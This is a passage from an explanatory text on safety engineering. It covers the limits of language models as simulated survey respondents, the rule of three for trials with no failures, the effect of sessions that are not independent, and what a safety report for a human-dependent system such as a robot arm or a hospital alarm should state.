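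Comparing several simulators cannot replace a human sample. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The six models shared 58 percent of the variance in their errors, so they could agree closely and still be wrong. Zerhoudi then estimated the shared error on each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the models' results for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. A correction can partly carry over to people outside the sample, but an error of 12.9 points would still be far too large for most safety claims. The study also used opinion surveys, in which nobody interacts with a machine.

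### When a trial finds no failures

Paired correction can be misleading when failures are rare. If neither people nor the simulator fails on any of 200 paired tasks, every difference between them is zero, and the usual formula gives the correction a margin of error of zero, even though people could still fail on other tasks.

The rule of three gives a better answer. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. With no failures in 300 human sessions, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For the 200 paired tasks, the bound is 1.5 percent.

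This bound requires no human model, but it does require sessions that are independent and represent future use. If 30 people take part in ten sessions each, and whether a session fails depends mainly on the person, the trial is closer to 30 observations than 300, and the bound is closer to 10 percent. Thumm and colleagues had a similar problem because consecutive predictions used almost the same movements, and they adjusted for it by counting fewer predictions.

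Showing that fewer than one session in 100,000 fails would take 300,000 sessions without a failure. For rates that low, engineers therefore have to combine human data with a model or with a design that limits the harm from people's mistakes.

### What a safety report should state

Readers can judge a conditional guarantee only if they know its condition. Thumm and colleagues set a good example with their robot arm by listing their main assumptions in one place, including the speed limit for people. A safety report for any system that depends on people should give:

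- The human model. For the robot arm, this includes the assumptions that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second and that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact.
- The data behind the model. The report should distinguish measurements from conventions and guesses. The 30-second limit for the dressing robot, for example, was an informed assumption.
- The population. The report should describe both the people in the data and the people who will use the system. A handover test with volunteers who have practised reveals little about frail patients.
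- The sensitivity of the result. If a hospital accepts a 0.5 percent chance that three alarms in a row go unanswered, nurses have to answer at least 83 percent of alarms, assuming each response is independent. Engineers should choose the acceptable error before they compare the model with people, as Zerhoudi did. If they base it on the uncertainty in the human data, a smaller sample makes a poor model easier to accept.
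- The observation that would void the claim. For the robot arm, one recorded approach faster than 1.6 metres per second would be enough. For the alarm, it could be a response rate below 83 percent or a single nurse who switches the alarm off. The report should also name who is responsible for looking for such observations, and what happens to the system if they find one.
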